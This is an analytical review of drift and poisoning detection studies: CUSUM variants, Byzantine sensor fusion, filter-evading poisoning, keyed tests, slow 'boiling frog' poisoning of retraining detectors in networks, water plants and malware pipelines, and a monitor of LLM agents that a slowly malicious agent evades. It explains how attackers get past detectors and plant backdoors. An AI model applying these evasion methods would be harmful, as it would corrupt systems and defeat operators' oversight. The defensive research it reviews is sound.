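CUSUM's guarantees assume that the operator knows how the data behaves when nothing is wrong. *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (Hong, 2026) studies a harder case, in which a neural network learns what is normal. The paper is a single-author preprint that uses simple networks and artificial drift. For each of four simulated walking robots (HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant), Hong trained a network to predict the next sensor readings from the current readings and the robot's action. A large prediction error suggests that something has changed.

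Each run lasted 1,000 steps. After 300 normal steps, Hong added a growing offset of εt to the robot's velocity readings, where t is the number of steps since the drift began. Three families of detectors monitored the prediction error. One flagged a high smoothed average, one a high variance, and one values above the 95th or 99th percentile of normal errors. Hong tested 16 values of ε, with 80 runs for each combination of settings.

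In every case, the share of runs with an alarm rose steeply from near 0% to near 100% as ε passed a threshold. For HalfCheetah, the threshold was between 0.0003 and 0.004 per step, depending on the detector's settings. Larger networks predicted better but had nearly the same threshold. Hong explains that the main detector measures errors relative to their normal variation, which shrinks as the network improves.

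Hong describes drift below the threshold as absorbed into normal variation, but the limited length of the runs is a simpler explanation. Drift half as fast takes twice as many steps to reach the same offset, and every run ended 700 steps after the drift began. The threshold is probably the slowest drift that a detector can catch within 700 steps, and would be lower in longer runs.

The most surprising result is that none of the detectors detected periodic drift on any robot, even at the highest ε of 0.5. The offset was ε · sin(2πt/100), which repeats every 100 steps. Hong argues that positive and negative deviations cancel over each cycle, so the prediction error contains no information about the drift.

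Hong measures the error as a squared distance, which doesn't fit this explanation. Let r be the normal error and p the part that the offset adds. If p averages zero over a cycle and is unrelated to r, the average of ‖r + p‖² is the average of ‖r‖² plus the average of ‖p‖². The error should therefore rise, because the positive and negative values of p no longer cancel once they are squared.

In one comparison with ε = 0.01, only the linear offset stood out, partly because it was much larger. The linear offset reaches 700ε by the end of a run, which was 7 in this comparison, while the periodic offset never exceeds ε.

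The size of the offset can't fully explain why the detectors missed periodic drift, though. On HalfCheetah, the most sensitive settings caught about half of the linear drifts with ε = 0.0003, which end at an offset of only 0.21, so a periodic offset of up to 0.5 should be detectable. Perhaps the periodic offset changes so little between steps that it affects the current reading and the next one almost equally, and the network's prediction moves with it. Hong's results also seem inconsistent, because detectors on Walker2d raised alarms in 12% to 44% of runs with almost no drift, but almost never under periodic drift. A fair test would give both kinds of drift the same maximum offset. Until someone runs it, the study is weak evidence that this type of monitoring can't detect periodic drift.

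Hopper, a one-legged robot, often failed before any detector raised an alarm. With ε = 0.05, it fell on average 25 steps after the drift began, while the detectors needed about 50 steps of data. Hopper was fragile and fell in about half of the runs even with almost no drift. But the problem applies to any system that a small change can break, because the system may fail before a detector has accumulated enough evidence.

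Hong also tried CUSUM, which raised false alarms in more than 95% of runs without drift. The prediction errors vary over time even when the sensors work, and CUSUM adds up those variations just as it adds up the error in a badly estimated baseline.

### Many sensors, some of them faulty

If several sources observe the same event, an operator can detect it sooner by combining their evidence. Bayraktar and Lai (2013) show in *Byzantine Fault Tolerant Distributed Quickest Change Detection* that a single bad sensor can ruin the obvious method, which is to pool all the readings in one CUSUM.

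If one sensor reports ever higher values, it pushes the pooled sum up steadily, even when nothing has changed. The average time to a false alarm then grows only in proportion to the limit, rather than exponentially as it does when all sensors report correctly. To make false alarms ten times rarer, the operator has to raise the limit about tenfold, which also makes the detection delay about ten times longer. If all sensors reported correctly, the delay would grow only by a fixed amount.

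Their remedy is to run a separate CUSUM for each sensor and act only when a second sensor raises an alarm. One bad sensor can't trigger action alone, and if it never raises an alarm, two good sensors still can. The delay again grows only with the logarithm of the time to a false alarm. If up to M sensors may be bad, the operator waits for alarms from M + 1 sensors. This requires that fewer than half of the sensors be bad, since otherwise they could prevent detection by raising no alarms.

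Fellouris, Bayraktar and Lai (2016), in *Efficient Byzantine Sequential Change Detection*, extend this to changes that only some of the honest sensors can see. They compare three rules:

- wait until a set number of sensors have each raised an alarm at some point
- wait until that number of sensors are above the limit at the same time
- add up the smallest CUSUM values and wait until the sum passes a limit

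The third rule leaves out the M largest values, so a bad sensor can't force an alarm by reporting extreme readings. If the change affects B honest sensors and false alarms are very rare, this rule detects the change B − M times as fast as the first rule. Suppose spam increases everywhere, but one of the five suppliers has a fault and keeps reporting 10%. Then B is 4 and M is 1, so adding up the four smallest values is about three times as fast as waiting for two alarms. With only three sensors, one of them bad, the order reverses and waiting for two alarms is best. Simulations with one bad sensor agreed with both predictions.

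The theory assumes that honest sensors are independent, that the change is sudden, and that the operator knows the distributions before and after it. These assumptions rarely hold for real suppliers.

All three rules also need more than M honest sensors to observe the change. If only supplier C's rate rises, its CUSUM raises an alarm in week 7, but the operator waits for a second alarm, which would come only by chance. Ignoring a lone alarm makes sense when the aim is to detect a general rise in spam, because one faulty supplier could have caused the alarm. An operator who also wants to find faulty suppliers should investigate it.

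## How a deliberate attacker differs from a random fault

Supplier C's alarm may be caused by a random fault, such as a software bug, or by a deliberate attacker. The corruption from a random fault doesn't depend on its effect on the model. A tired annotator, for example, mislabels messages whether or not they matter to the model. A deliberate attacker chooses the corruption for its effect. An *adaptive attacker* also knows the detector and chooses data that will get past it.

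### Random and malicious noise at 10%

Suppose there are two possible labels and each label has the same probability η of being wrong, whatever the message. A model with a true error rate e disagrees with a label if the model is wrong and the label is right, or the other way round. This happens with probability

e(1 − η) + (1 − e)η = η + (1 − 2η)e

With random label noise of η = 10%, a perfect model disagrees with 10% of the labels, and a model that is wrong about 5% of messages disagrees with 14%. The perfect model still looks better, and more data makes the gap clearer. Dana Angluin and Philip Laird proved in 1988 that a learner can average out random label noise in this way for any η below one half. Their bound on the amount of data grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2η)², which is about 1.6 for 10% noise and 25 for 40%.

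Michael Kearns and Ming Li analysed an attacker who controls a share α of the items and can replace them with anything. They proved that, except in trivial problems, no learner can guarantee an error rate below

α/(1 − α)

however much data it has. For α = 10%, the limit is 11.1%.

An attacker can force a tie between right and wrong labels, as supplier C did when it labelled a bank's messages "spam". Suppose the operator collects 10,000 messages, of which the attacker controls 1,000, and 1,000 of the 9,000 honest messages come from a courier company. The attacker can imitate the courier's messages and give its 1,000 copies the opposite label. A learner that chooses the wrong label misclassifies all the courier's messages, or 11.1% of the honest messages, and more data in the same proportions doesn't break the tie. Random noise at 10% would leave about 900 of the 1,000 courier messages with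 the right label, so the learner could go with the majority.

Known methods that run in reasonable time may tolerate much less than this limit. Kearns and Li showed how to convert any efficient learner that needs m clean items into one that tolerates a malicious share of order (log m)/m, or the target error rate if that is smaller. For m = 1,000, (log m)/m is about 0.7%, leaving out constants. Their attacker can't choose which items to replace, but in a stricter model called *nasty noise*, the attacker sees the whole data set and then picks the items. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) gives a general guarantee of the same order for that model. Both guarantees cover every learnable problem, and methods designed for a particular problem can do better.

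### Poison that passes the filters

Ordinary learners can do much worse than Kearns and Li's limit. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, attacked linear classifiers that trained on filtered data. They added poisoned items equal to 3% of the clean data, and the filter removed the most unusual 5% of each class. The classifier's error rate still rose from 3% to 24% on the Enron collection of spam and legitimate e-mails, and from 12% to 29% on IMDB film reviews. An attacker with this share of the data can force an error of only about 3% on the best possible learner, so the 21-percentage-point rise on Enron is about seven times the theoretical minimum.

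The researchers tested five filters, one at a time, and counted an attack as successful only if it did serious damage against all of them. The filters removed items that

- were far from the average of their class
- were far from that average along the line between the two classes
- had a high loss under a model trained on all the data
- didn't fit the main patterns of variation in the data
- were far from their fifth-nearest neighbour

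The last filter works well against faults that affect items independently, because those items tend to be isolated. An attacker can place poisoned items close together, so that each has near neighbours and looks normal. A cluster can also pass the loss filter. Fitting one strange item barely lowers a model's total loss, but fitting a whole cluster lowers it more, so the model learns the cluster and the poisoned items end up with a low loss.

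Clustering doesn't get poisoned items past filters based on class averages, because 3% of the data can hardly move an average. To get past these filters, Koh and colleagues treated the filter's boundary as a constraint and searched for the most damaging items inside it. They also proved that clustering need not weaken the attack. If the filter accepts a fixed convex region for each class, an attacker can make any achievable change to a standard two-class linear model with just two distinct items, one per class, each repeated as often as needed. An operator could delete exact repeats, but the attacker could avoid this by adding small random variations.

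The attacker in these experiments had large advantages because it knew the clean data, the test set and how the operator trained the model. Two image data sets were harder to attack, and earlier work had proved limits on how much damage an attack on them could do. The poisoned items passed the filters, but a person might have noticed them. A poisoned e-mail, for example, was a list of word counts that might not correspond to any sentence a person could write.

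The same filters stopped the older attacks that Koh and colleagues tried, none of which took the filters into account. A filter's success against such attacks is therefore poor evidence that it will stop an adaptive attacker.

### Tests with a secret key

An operator can make adaptation harder by keeping part of the test secret. The Mann-Whitney test, a common two-sample test, ranks all the values and checks whether those in one sample tend to be higher. In *Keyed Non-Parametric Hypothesis Tests Protecting Machine Learning From Poisoning Attacks*, Cheng, Chu and colleagues (2020) fooled it simply by comparing a million values from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 3 with a million values that were all either −15 or 15. The p-value was 0.99 because half of the second sample lay below almost everything in the first and half lay above it, so neither sample tended to be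 higher.

A KS test would detect this difference at once, because the largest gap between the two cumulative curves is about 0.5. But an attacker who knows the operator relies on KS tests could change how features relate to each other, which those tests miss.

Cheng and colleagues propose transforming both samples with a secret function, the key, before running the Mann-Whitney test. Squaring, for example, turns both −15 and 15 into 225, while the squares of the honest values average 9, so the test easily detects the difference. For each check, the operator draws several random polynomials, tests the samples after each transformation and combines the p-values. They tried nine polynomials on samples of 50 values, running 1,000 simulations of each of four versions of the attack. The combined p-values stayed close to zero for poisoned samples, and the results for honest samples didn't appear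 to get much worse.

Cubing leaves −15 and 15 at opposite ends, so the test still finds nothing, and the researchers warn that operators have to choose the key functions carefully. The keys were polynomials of degree 2 to 4 with coefficients of −1, 0 or 1. The constant term doesn't affect the ranks, and changing every sign only reverses them, which leaves 39 different tests. An attacker could in principle prepare data that passes all 39, so a real system would need many more keys.

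The false-alarm rate also needs checking. Stouffer's method, which combines the p-values, assumes that the tests are independent, but all nine use the same data. If their results tend to agree, unpoisoned data will produce very small combined p-values more often than it should.

Secrecy is hard to maintain when the attacker gets feedback. Cheng and colleagues assume that the attacker can't use the model until training is complete. Someone who can query it between updates may be able to tell from the poison's effect whether it got through. A supplier could learn the same thing from which deliveries the operator pays for. Drawing a new key each time makes this feedback less useful, but the attacker can still learn which kinds of poison usually get through.

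The method also needs a trusted sample, and the experiments used only one column of artificial numbers. A key can't help detect changes in data that the test doesn't examine. If the test covers only the messages, for example, it will miss supplier C's false labels.

### Sources, timing and false alarms

An attacker can wait until the operator expects unusual data, whereas a random fault is as likely to begin in an ordinary week as in a holiday week. If supplier C's false spam labels start in December, they coincide with a real rise in spam, and the operator may attribute both to the season. An attacker can also target the supplier with the weakest security or the largest share of the training data, or coordinate the corruption of several suppliers' data.

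Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, consider attackers who target the drift detector. During a stable period, an attacker can send data that looks like a new pattern, so that the detector raises an alarm and the system retrains on false data. During a real change, contradictory data can slow or prevent the model's adaptation. If people label only the items that seem most informative, the attacker's items can also use up the labelling budget, because the operator pays for an expert's time even when the expert recognises the items as false.

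Attackers can also benefit from false alarms without getting any poison into the model. In Meta's design, an alarm keeps the old model in service, so repeated alarms would leave users with an outdated one. Koh and colleagues mention an attacker who tricks a filter into discarding good data, but they didn't test this. Frequent false alarms can lead an operator to make the detector less sensitive. If someone triggers a false alarm about supplier C every month, the operator may raise the CUSUM limit from 5 to 8. The alarm about the steady rise in C's spam labels would then come two weeks later.

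Korycki and Krawczyk propose a detector meant to follow real drift but ignore false drift. It uses a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network that learns to compress its inputs and reconstruct them. The detector measures the reconstruction error on batches of 25 to 100 items and raises an alarm when the trend in that error no longer helps predict the next trend. To protect against poisoned data, it also limits how much items with extreme losses affect training and switches off inputs that the network classifies as noise.

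They compared it with five other detectors on 12 data streams, six artificial and six real. One type of simulated attack changed between 5% and 25% of the labels at random, and the other inserted between 10 and 100 false patterns of 250 items each. They define their main measure as the share of performance lost but treat higher values as better, so the published figures are probably the share kept. If so, the new detector kept an average of about 82% of its performance with changed labels, compared with 66% for the best alternative, and 75% with false patterns, compared with 46%. It had the best score on every stream. When they removed each of its two protections in turn, they found that limiting extreme losses helped more against changed labels, while switching off noisy inputs helped more against false patterns.

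These results don't show that the detector can resist an attacker. Changing labels at random is what a random fault does, and nobody designed the false patterns to get past this detector. The researchers also measured the accuracy of a classifier that relied on each detector, which doesn't show how often the detector mistook a false pattern for a real one. On a stream of a million items, 100 false patterns make up only about 2.5% of the data, so it is unclear why the reported accuracy with the other detectors was worse than random guessing.

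Korycki and Krawczyk's proposal depends on their assumption that real drift will become more common as the stream continues, while attacks will come in short periods and make up a small share of the data. An attacker can break this assumption by adding a little more poison each week, which produces data that fits their description of real drift.

### Worst-case faults and careless attackers

Many faults aren't random. A labelling tool may fail only on newsletters, and a clinic may lose records only for some patients. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption*, examined 398 public census tables in which more than 1,100 columns had gaps. For 91% of these columns, they could use the other columns to predict which values were missing, with an F1 score above 0.9.

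The SAVAGE system searches for the most damaging errors that could still happen by accident. Users can specify which kinds of error are realistic. SAVAGE tries different rules for where the errors occur, such as "income is missing for young people who work part-time", and adjusts details such as the age limit and the share of missing values. For each version, it runs the whole pipeline, including any data cleaning, and measures how badly the resulting model performs. It keeps the most damaging rules and extends them with more conditions.

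In a diabetes data set, the most damaging rule deleted values for people who had type 2 diabetes, no family history of it and at most two pregnancies. With errors in 10% of the rows, the model's F1 score fell from 0.95 to 0.81. The rules that researchers had written by hand for an earlier benchmark lowered it only to 0.88. With errors in 30% of the rows, the score was 0.36 under the most damaging rule and 0.87 under the handwritten ones.

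Zhu and colleagues also compared SAVAGE with two poisoning attacks, including one from 2023, on a model that predicts whether people earn more than $50,000. The pipeline cleaned the data before training. The table gives the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen high earner above a randomly chosen low earner. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Corruption | 10% of rows | 30% | 50% |
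|---|---|---|---|
| Random, worst of 100 attempts | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Back-gradient attack (2017) | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Gradient Canceling attack (2023) | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| SAVAGE | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.42 |

An accident can therefore do more damage than a deliberate attack that affects the same number of rows. This doesn't mean that accidents are generally worse, because the two attacks choose which rows to alter at random and were designed for simpler pipelines. An attacker could also run SAVAGE and use its results.

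The worst accidents also seem to be rare. Using data about employees, Zhu and colleagues listed all 5,619 combinations of columns that could influence which values go missing in a single column, and tuned the errors for each combination to do as much damage as possible. For 87% of the combinations, the AUC fell by less than 0.08. Only 16 combinations, or 0.3%, lowered it by 0.24 or more. A fault would produce one of those 16 only by coincidence, whereas an attacker can search for them. Nobody knows how often real faults come close to the worst case, because they aren't distributed randomly across these combinations.

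Suppose instead that the attacker is careless, such as an annotator with a grudge who gives false labels to a random 10% of messages. This is deliberate poisoning, but the data looks the same as if the annotator had mislabeled them out of tiredness. Angluin and Laird's result therefore applies, and the operator can compensate with about 1.6 times as much data.

Intent is thus a poor guide to how much damage a given set of bad items will do. A defence built for random noise can handle a careless annotator but may fail against the worst accidents. Kearns and Li's analysis covers both, because it allows the corrupted items to be anything. Intent matters more after the operator blocks the source of the bad items, because a malicious annotator, unlike a bug, may return under another name and choose the messages more carefully.

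### Whether data can reveal intent

No detector can prove an attack from data alone, because a bug could, in principle, produce any data that an attacker could. A detector's result depends only on the data it receives, so if a bug and an attacker deliver identical data, the detector must give the same result for both and can't always be right about the cause.

The argument rules out certainty, but data can still make one cause much more likely than the other. Suppose that when a supplier's labels go wrong, the cause is an attack in 1% of cases and a fault in 99%. The operator then finds that nearly all of C's false labels concern one company. If half of all attacks look like this but only one fault in a thousand does, the odds of an attack are

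(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 5

to 1, which is a probability of about 83%. These numbers are invented, and few operators have seen enough attacks to estimate the real ones.

An adaptive attacker can remove this evidence by copying a common fault. If C's false labels fall on newsletters of all kinds, as they would with a familiar software bug, the probability of an attack may stay near 1%. But false labels on random newsletters do little to block a particular competitor, so the attacker has to accept doing less damage or hide a few targeted labels among many ordinary errors.

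Operators may have evidence besides the data, and provenance is probably the most useful. If C's records show that all the false labels came from one version of its software, the operator can ask C to run that version on old messages. If it makes the same mistakes, the software caused them, but this doesn't show whether a programmer introduced the error on purpose. Records that show one employee changing labels by hand are stronger evidence of an attack, though someone may have stolen that employee's account. C keeps these records itself, so a dishonest supplier could alter them.

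The operator can also change the test and see what happens. If it lowers the alarm limit and C's spam rate then levels off just below the new limit, a bug is an unlikely explanation. However, an honest supplier that hears about stricter checks may also improve its work, so the reaction shows only that someone is responding to the test. If nothing changes, the operator learns little, because a patient attacker may not react, and neither can one that doesn't know about the change. This method also conflicts with secret keys, because an attacker can only react to a change it can observe, and a key is supposed to keep it from observing the change.

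Asking who gains is the weakest of these checks. If a filter blocks one company's messages, that company's competitors benefit whether the cause was an attack or a bug. An attacker who wants to discredit a supplier may gain nothing from the mislabelled messages, and could choose which messages to mislabel so that suspicion falls on someone else. A motive can suggest whose accounts and records to examine, but it adds little if many people had one.

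The operator can act before it knows whether a bug or an attacker caused the problem. It can stop training on C's new labels, keep the data as evidence and have someone relabel a sample. It needs to know the cause to decide what to do after that. If it was a bug, C can fix it and relabel the affected messages. If it was an attacker, the operator also has to check the labels that C delivered before the alarm and watch the other four suppliers for signs of the same attacker.

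## Slow poisoning of systems that keep retraining

If an attacker is behind supplier C's false labels, the labels delivered before the alarm have already damaged the spam filter trained on them. If the operator uses a moving baseline, they have also changed what counts as normal for C. A patient attacker can exploit this, because many retraining systems accept only data that looks normal, then recalculate what is normal from the data they accepted. Each item the attacker gets accepted makes a slightly more extreme item acceptable next time.

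### How far each item moves the mean

The effect is easiest to calculate for a detector that stores the mean of its data and accepts new items within a distance R of that mean. Accepted items then become part of the mean. To get an item at a distance of R + D accepted, an attacker has to move the mean by D towards it. A poisoned item moves the mean furthest if it lies in that direction at the edge of the accepted region.

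Suppose first that the detector has a fixed memory of n items, and each new item replaces an average one. A poisoned item then moves the mean by R/n, so moving it by D takes about

nD/R

items. If the detector keeps everything, each new item counts for less than the one before. After i poisoned items, the mean has moved by

R · [1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i)] ≈ R · ln((n + i)/n)

Setting this equal to D and solving for i gives about

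n(e^(D/R) − 1)

items. For a detector that starts with 1,000 items, the two formulas give these numbers:

| Distance the mean has to move | Fixed memory | Unlimited memory |
|---|---|---|
| R | 1,000 | 1,700 |
| 3R | 3,000 | 19,000 |
| 5R | 5,000 | 147,000 |

Both agree with the published theory. Kloft and Laskov (2010) show in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* that a linear amount of poison is enough against a fixed memory. They credit Nelson and Joseph (2006) with the result that unlimited memory requires an exponential amount.

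The speed of the attack also depends on which item the detector drops. If it drops one at random, the mean moves at the same average speed as in the formula. If it drops the oldest, the attack is faster, because the detector first drops clean items, which lie further and further behind the moving mean. Moving the mean by 3R then takes about 1,700 items instead of 3,000.

### Honest data pulls the mean back

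These figures assume that every new item comes from the attacker. Now suppose the attacker supplies a share ν of the new items, and the honest ones are still centred where they always were. Once the mean has moved by D, an average new item pushes it forward by νR/n and pulls it back by (1 − ν)D/n. The two balance at

D = R · ν/(1 − ν)

An attacker with 10% of the data can therefore move the mean by at most R/9, however long the attack lasts. To move it by 3R, the attacker needs 75% of the data. Kloft and Laskov also find a strict upper limit on the attacker's gain when the attacker's share is limited, and their tests on real web traffic support their bounds.

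The limit holds only while the detector accepts the honest items. If the mean moves far enough for the detector to reject some of them, the rejected items no longer pull the mean back. But those rejections are false alarms, which an operator may notice, so Kloft and Laskov also analyse an attacker who has to keep the false-alarm rate below a set level.

An operator with several suppliers can limit poisoning by calculating one baseline from all their data. If an attacker controls supplier C, a baseline calculated only from C's data has ν = 1, and no honest data limits how far the attacker can move the mean. If the baseline uses all five suppliers, C supplies a fifth of the data and can move the mean by at most R/4. However, a shared baseline needs a larger R if honest suppliers differ from each other.

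### What a long memory costs

A detector with unlimited memory can start to reject honest data that drifts, even though unlimited memory looks like the safer choice. Suppose the data moves by R every 1,000 items. The mean of the last 1,000 items lags behind the newest data by R/2, so a detector that uses it still accepts typical items. The mean of everything since the drift began lags by half of the total movement. After 2,000 items that lag is R, and a detector that uses this mean starts to reject typical items. If it learns only from items it accepts, it may never catch up.

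Kloft and Laskov make the same objection to the 2006 result, because unlimited memory makes it harder for a detector to adjust to legitimate change. Shortening the memory to fix this also makes poisoning easier.

### Backbone network traffic

*ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studied slow poisoning of a detector for backbone networks, using traffic data from the Abilene research network. The detector uses principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which traffic on the network's links varies most. In Abilene, four directions captured most of the variation. The detector treats variation in those directions as normal and raises an alarm if too much of a measurement lies outside them. It retrains every week on the previous week's traffic, excluding anything it flagged.

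To flood a victim with traffic without triggering an alarm, the attacker first adds extra traffic on the same route while the detector is collecting training data. The detector then learns that large swings on that route are normal. In the slow version, called Boiling Frog, the attacker starts with a little extra traffic and adds more each week. Each week's model is slightly more tolerant than the last, so it removes less of the extra traffic from the next training set.

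Adding a moderate amount of traffic within one training week brought the detector close to random guessing. Slow poisoning could make the detector miss as many attacks with far less added traffic, but it took longer.

Rubinstein and colleagues' defence changes how the detector measures variation. Variance squares each deviation, so a few extreme values can dominate it. They replaced it with the median absolute deviation, the typical distance from the median, which a few extreme values barely change. They also set the alarm threshold to allow for more large errors in normal traffic. The new detector did about as well as the old one when there was no poisoning. Under poisoning, it did much better on nearly all routes through the network and rejected more of the contaminated training data.

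The tests included an attacker who knew all current and future traffic and could add traffic anywhere. Rubinstein and colleagues consider this unrealistic but used it to see how much damage was possible. The defence still has a limit, because a median ignores extreme values only while they are a minority, and choosing a different statistic would not remove that limit.

### Water treatment

Sensors in a factory or water plant measure quantities that are linked by physical laws. If more water flows into a tank than out, the level rises. An attacker who falsifies the level readings must also keep them consistent with the flow readings, or the detector may detect the mismatch.

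Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, tested whether this protects a detector that keeps retraining. The detector was an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its inputs and reconstructs them. It raises an alarm if the reconstruction is too far from the input readings, and it retrains only on readings that caused no alarm. The attacker knows everything about the detector and can falsify one sensor. The attacker might aim to report a low level in a full tank, so that the plant keeps filling it until it overflows.

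The researchers used data from SWaT, a small water treatment plant built for research in Singapore, and tried to poison the detector so that it would miss ten recorded attacks. None of the ten went undetected at its original size. When the researchers made the false readings less extreme, four attacks went undetected, but one of those needed no poison because its error was already below the alarm threshold. Poisoning helped the other three, with false readings at about 34% to 70% of their original size. Adding two related signals to the model stopped all three, and halving the alarm threshold stopped the fourth.

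In tests on artificial signals, the amount of poison needed grew almost in proportion to the size of the training set, as in the formula nD/R. To make the largest changes that succeeded, the attacker had to supply more data than the detector had originally trained on.

The results of a follow-up study, *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021), are less reassuring. The researchers tried seven attacks on the same plant. When the detector processed two consecutive readings at a time, all seven succeeded, six of them after one to three poisoned sequences. When it processed 10, 20 or 30 readings at a time, six still succeeded but usually needed more poisoned sequences, up to 39. The other attack, which faked a slow fall in a tank's level, failed only because the researchers had halved the alarm threshold for that test. With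 the normal threshold, it succeeded after one or two poisoned sequences.

The size of the attacks probably explains part of the difference between the studies. In the first, many false readings were far outside the normal range, in one case by more than 20 times its width. In the second, the researchers recreated the attacks on normal data, and no reading changed by more than the width of that range. Retraining may protect fairly well against absurd values but much less against plausible ones.

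Kravchik and colleagues also found that some protections had little downside. They could lower the threshold to a quarter of its normal value without causing false alarms on the plant's data. Looking at 40 readings at a time instead of one lowered the F1 score for detecting attacks only from 0.846 to 0.824.

Another defence combines two detectors, one that processes 2 readings at a time and one that processes 22, and raises an alarm if either detector does. The table shows how many poisoned sequences an attack on artificial signals needed to go undetected.

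| Detector | Smaller attack | Larger attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2 readings at a time | 5 | 8 |
| 22 readings at a time | 3 | 5 |
| Both | 12 | 62 |

The pair was much harder to poison than either detector alone, even though the detector with the longer window was the weaker of the two here. Data that shifts one model in the direction the attacker wants apparently doesn't shift the other in the same way. The larger attack used about six times as much poison as there was original training data, which would take a long time to deliver and give people more chances to notice. But the attack eventually succeeded, and the researchers tried only one of their two attack methods against the pair.

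### Quiet preparation and a sudden drop

An attacker can also weaken a model gradually and then do most of the damage at once. In 2021 Pang and colleagues introduced *accumulative poisoning*, an attack on models that learn from a stream of data. The attacker first feeds the model slightly altered items that do limited harm but make it fragile. A final batch then causes a sudden drop in accuracy. To choose the items, the attacker must track the model's state as it learns.

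Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery*, propose a way to find these items. They run each new item through the current model and an older copy, then measure how much the two outputs differ. The method relies on the attacker adapting the items to the current model but not to the older one. They call the difference *Memorization Discrepancy*, which is a different measure from the discrepancy used to compare sources.

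The older copy has to be old enough for poisoned items to score higher than clean ones. With one type of network trained on small photographs (CIFAR-10), when the copy was four training passes old, clean items scored 0.52 and poisoned items 0.33, so the poison looked more normal than the clean data. At 28 passes, clean items scored 2.0 and poisoned items 3.7. The researchers also tried photographs of house numbers, which are unusual for this model but harmless. As the copy's age increased, scores rose more sharply for the poisoned items than for the house numbers, so the measure may help to distinguish poison from ordinary drift.

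The defence adjusts suspicious items before the model trains on them. The table gives the model's accuracy on CIFAR-10, which was 86.3% before the attack. The last column gives its accuracy with the same defence active but no attack.

| Defence | After preparation | After the final batch | Without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7% | 50.4% | 84.4% |
| Gradient clipping | 79.7% | 75.1% | 86.2% |
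| Adjusting all items | 80.1% | 75.3% | 77.2% |
| Adjusting suspicious items | 81.2% | 77.3% | 84.7% |

*Gradient clipping*, a standard technique that limits how far one batch can change the model, provides most of the benefit. The new defence was about two percentage points better than clipping after the attack and 1.5 points worse when there was no attack. Its main advantage is over adjusting every item, which damages clean data.

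The preparation was also fairly easy to notice in these tests. Without a defence, accuracy fell by more than ten points before the final batch, and an operator with a clean test set would notice that drop. The preparation lasted only one batch of 100 images without a defence and three batches with a defence. The experiment shows how damage can build up over a few updates, but it is weak evidence about poisoning that takes months.

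Zhu, Guo and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows about the measure and keeps the two models' outputs close together. Tightening this constraint reduced the drop caused by the final batch from 30 points to 5. They ran this test on a model without the defence, so it shows that hiding weakens the attack, but not how often the defence would catch an attacker who hides only partly.

### Malware detectors

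Companies that detect malware have little choice but to keep retraining their detectors, because people find about 560,000 new malicious programs every day, by one estimate. Anyone can upload files to the services that collect these programs.

Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz (2026), in *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines*, altered malicious programs so that they still worked but looked more like harmless ones, then added them to a detector's training data with the label "harmless". Programs with the lightest alterations, at 2.85% of the training data, reduced the share of malware that the detector caught from 94.7% to 86.0%. None of the heavier alterations lowered it below 92.9%. Performance remained stable when the altered programs were added with correct labels.

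The poison damaged the detector less than the fall in detection suggests. The false-alarm rate also fell, from 3.2% to 0.9%, and the AUC stayed at 0.992, so the detector ranked programs by risk almost as well as before. The poison seems mainly to have led to a stricter threshold for calling a program malicious, so an operator could probably recover most of the lost detections by lowering it.

The researchers' defence is a filter made of three models that each examine different properties of a file. A file enters the training data only if all three agree on it. The filter stopped 95.6% of the most heavily altered programs, and the model that examines file structure stopped 94.2% on its own. These programs were the easiest to notice, not the ones that did the most damage, though Dolejš and colleagues report that the structural model also detects the lighter alterations easily. The filter also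 rejected 15.5% of the clean data. At that rate, a system receiving 560,000 files a day would leave people about 87,000 to check or discard.

*Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) studies a pipeline that chooses its training data in the opposite way. A drift detector picks out the files that look least like the old training data, people check them, and the system retrains on them with correct labels. The attacker's files therefore have to look unusual to get into the training data, but the real malware used later has to look ordinary so that nobody checks it.

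Yang and colleagues' attacker planted a backdoor using harmless, correctly labelled files that contained a trigger. This worked very well against the malware classifier alone. On one data set, 100 poisoned files were enough to make the classifier pass 87% to 100% of malware with the trigger. When the attack had to get past both the classifier and the drift detector, adding more poison sometimes made it less successful. The drift detectors in those cases used an autoencoder, which has to keep the poisoned files distinguishable to reconstruct them. Yang and colleagues explain that the autoencoder runs out of room near the centre of the harmless class and moves files with the trigger further out, where they look like drift.

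An operator can't count on this effect, which was clearest when the autoencoder was small. The two malware studies show that it can be hard to fool both a model and a second model of a different kind. But they tested only one round of retraining, so we don't know how well the second model would resist an attacker who adds a few files every week.

### Groups of AI agents

Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, directly tested slow attacks on groups of AI agents that learn from each other. Each of the five agents was a language model with its own store of remembered answers. The agents asked each other 50 questions, 40 with fixed correct answers and ten whose correct answers changed from time to time, as the answer to a question about the weather would. At each step, the monitor summarized the group's answers in one number and raised an alarm if that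 number was too many standard deviations from its level in a reference period.

The monitor raised repeated alarms when its reference period was fixed, because the agents kept learning. It raised few alarms when the reference period always covered the last 200 steps. The researchers then made one agent malicious from step 400, so that it gave meaningless answers to a growing share of questions, eventually 75%. The monitor raised clear alarms when the agent reached that level within 10 steps, but the monitored value stayed mostly within the limits when the agent took 800 steps. In the slower attack, the other agents' accuracy fell slowly and settled at a lower level than after the fast one.

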